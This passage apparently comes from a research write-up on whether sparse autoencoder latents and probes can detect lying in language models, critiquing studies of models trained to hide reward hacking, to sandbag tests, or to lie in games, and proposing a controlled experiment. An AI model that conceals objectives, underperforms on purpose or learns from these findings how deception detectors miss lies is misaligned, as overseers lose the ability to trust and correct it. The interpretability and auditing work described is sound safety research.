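| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

A latent that never fires scores exactly 0.5, so the four latents at 0.500 probably never fired. The one at 0.182 separates the groups fairly well but in the wrong direction, and reversing its sign would give 0.818. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to the analysis of deception rather than the act. Crewmates, who spend the game looking for impostors, would then activate it more.

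If DeLeeuw and colleagues had picked only from the bottom half of this table, they would have found silent or reversed latents in a dictionary that also contains two good detectors. It is less clear what those two detect. In their blog post on *Among Us*, the researchers note that the deception label is almost identical to the player's role. The prompt states that role, so a latent could score highly by responding to the word "Impostor". A reader proposed replacing the role names with neutral ones, which would test this.

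Steering failed here too. Small adjustments left impostors playing normally, and larger ones made the text incoherent. A latent that only encodes the assigned role would produce this pattern, since steering it would not necessarily change how the model plays.

### Concealment and confession

Whether a difference appears can also depend on which tokens are averaged. In *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, independent researcher James Hoffend studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it does so. Hoffend compared 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, one concealing this objective and one admitting it. When Hoffend averaged the activations over the response alone, 43 of 65,536 latents differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction. The difference disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation.

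Hoffend concludes that the signal is confined to the response, but the statistical test offers another explanation. Suppose the response is a tenth of the conversation, and concealment raises a latent's average over the response by 0.2. Suppose also that averages over responses and over prompts each have a standard deviation of 1. These are the t-statistics, treating the latent as linear:

| Average taken over | Difference | Unpaired test | Paired test |
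|---|---|---|---|
| Response only | 0.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Whole conversation | 0.02 | 0.9 | 8.5 |

Hoffend's text describes a paired test, but the published code runs an unpaired one. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so a paired test cancels the prompt's contribution, which an unpaired test leaves in as noise.

The code also averages the activations before encoding them, which can silence a latent that fires on many individual tokens. In the toy example from the first section, latent 3 fires on two of the four tokens. The average of the four activations is (2, 2, 1), which gives latent 3 a value of 0.5, below its threshold of 1.

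Other problems also make the 43 latents weak evidence about concealment. One of the five that Hoffend lists as passing has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, above the cutoff of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The code ran each response without its prompt, so the model's input didn't include the question it was supposedly evading. The code also left the start token in the average, where its unusually large vector has more weight in a short response than in a long one.

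Wording explains at least part of the difference. Latent 6725 responds to phrases such as "As an AI language model", and 53054 to praise for the question. For 53054, half the difference remained when the original Llama, which had no objective to hide, processed the same responses. Latent 33404 showed almost no difference in the original model. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend found that the latents associated with deflection appeared only after training to resist attempts to extract the secret. The response pairs seem to come from that same training, so these latents may partly reflect the model's familiarity with the texts.

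### When active latents mislead too

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained models to deliberately underperform on tests, and a blue team tried to identify them. After the game, the researchers applied Goodfire's SAE to two of these models, Cedar and Oak, both based on Llama 3.3 70B.

Latent 17006, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", seemed relevant. In Cedar, it was more active on the tests than on ordinary instructions, but it wasn't among the most active latents. It stood out in a comparison with the original Llama only after the researchers corrected for its lower activity on ordinary instructions, and the blue team couldn't have made that comparison because they had no access to the original model. The latent's activity was also only weakly related to the amount of underperformance.

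The original Llama, which wasn't underperforming, produced a more suspicious result. Its most active latent on the tests had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't explicitly refused any. The researchers thought an auditor could have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. They remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

Silence might also have been the correct result in this case. The red team trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's outputs, so Cedar may never have represented itself as holding back. This is less likely in *The Secret Agenda*, where the prompt includes the model's true role and some models explicitly planned the lie in their reasoning.

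### Whether models represent their lies

Evidence from outside SAE research makes a complete absence of a deception signal in the activations unlikely. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two specially trained models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe on the activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was a small transformer that read several layers, so the result doesn't show that a single latent could capture the difference.

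A simpler method worked in the model that DeLeeuw and colleagues steered. In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover subtracted the average activation for honest answers from the average for lies the model had chosen to tell. In Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting direction separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.92. Steering with this direction raised the tested models' rate of honest answers from at most 7% to at least 77%. Glover used other scenarios, so the direction might not work in the Slug game. Even so, a failure to steer with labelled latents is not evidence that nothing in Llama separates lies from honest answers.

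We can still conclude that the latents DeLeeuw and colleagues found by label, as their harness read them, missed most of the lies the team examined. That is a good reason not to rely on such a search to detect lies. It doesn't show that Gemma has no representation of lying, or that its SAEs contain no latent for it. It also doesn't show that the labels were wrong, since the harness may have read the wrong latents.

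### The smallest experiment that would decide

The experiment needs one model, an SAE made for that model, and lies that use the same words as honest statements. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B is suitable. Three automatic labels on Neuronpedia link latent 12748 in its layer-20 dictionary to deception or dishonesty. The newer SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained for Gemma 3 would also work.

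Each game assigns the model to the Snails or the Slugs and tells it that the voters want one or the other. The model wins if it is elected, and it answers in one fixed sentence:

| Assigned role | Voters want a Snail | Voters want a Slug |
|---|---|---|
| Snail | "I am a Snail" (true) | "I am a Slug" (lie) |
| Slug | "I am a Snail" (lie) | "I am a Slug" (true) |

The role, the wording and the voters' preference are each equally common among lies and truths, so none of them alone can distinguish the two. The model chooses its own answers, and the researcher runs games until each cell has 100 answers of the expected kind. The games should stay under 1,024 tokens and vary in their players and histories. The researcher trains the probes and selects latents on half of the games, then tests them on the other half, which has different team names. With 100 lies and 100 truths in the test set, a useless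 score would have an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of experiments.

Before the test, the harness has to reproduce the SAE's published figures, and latent 12748 has to fire on its top examples and on new texts about lying. The researcher then records 12748's activations and runs the three-probe test on the answer's tokens. If the probe on raw activations succeeds but 12748 doesn't fire, relying on the label misses lies that can be distinguished from truths in the model's activations, and the other two probes show where the information was lost.

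If the raw probe fails, the researcher should repeat it at every layer and try a nonlinear probe before concluding that the model doesn't represent lying. Even if all of these probes fail, that is evidence against such a representation only if the same probes can detect something comparably subtle in the same games. For example, they could be tested on whether they detect, before the model answers, if its assigned role matches the one the voters want.
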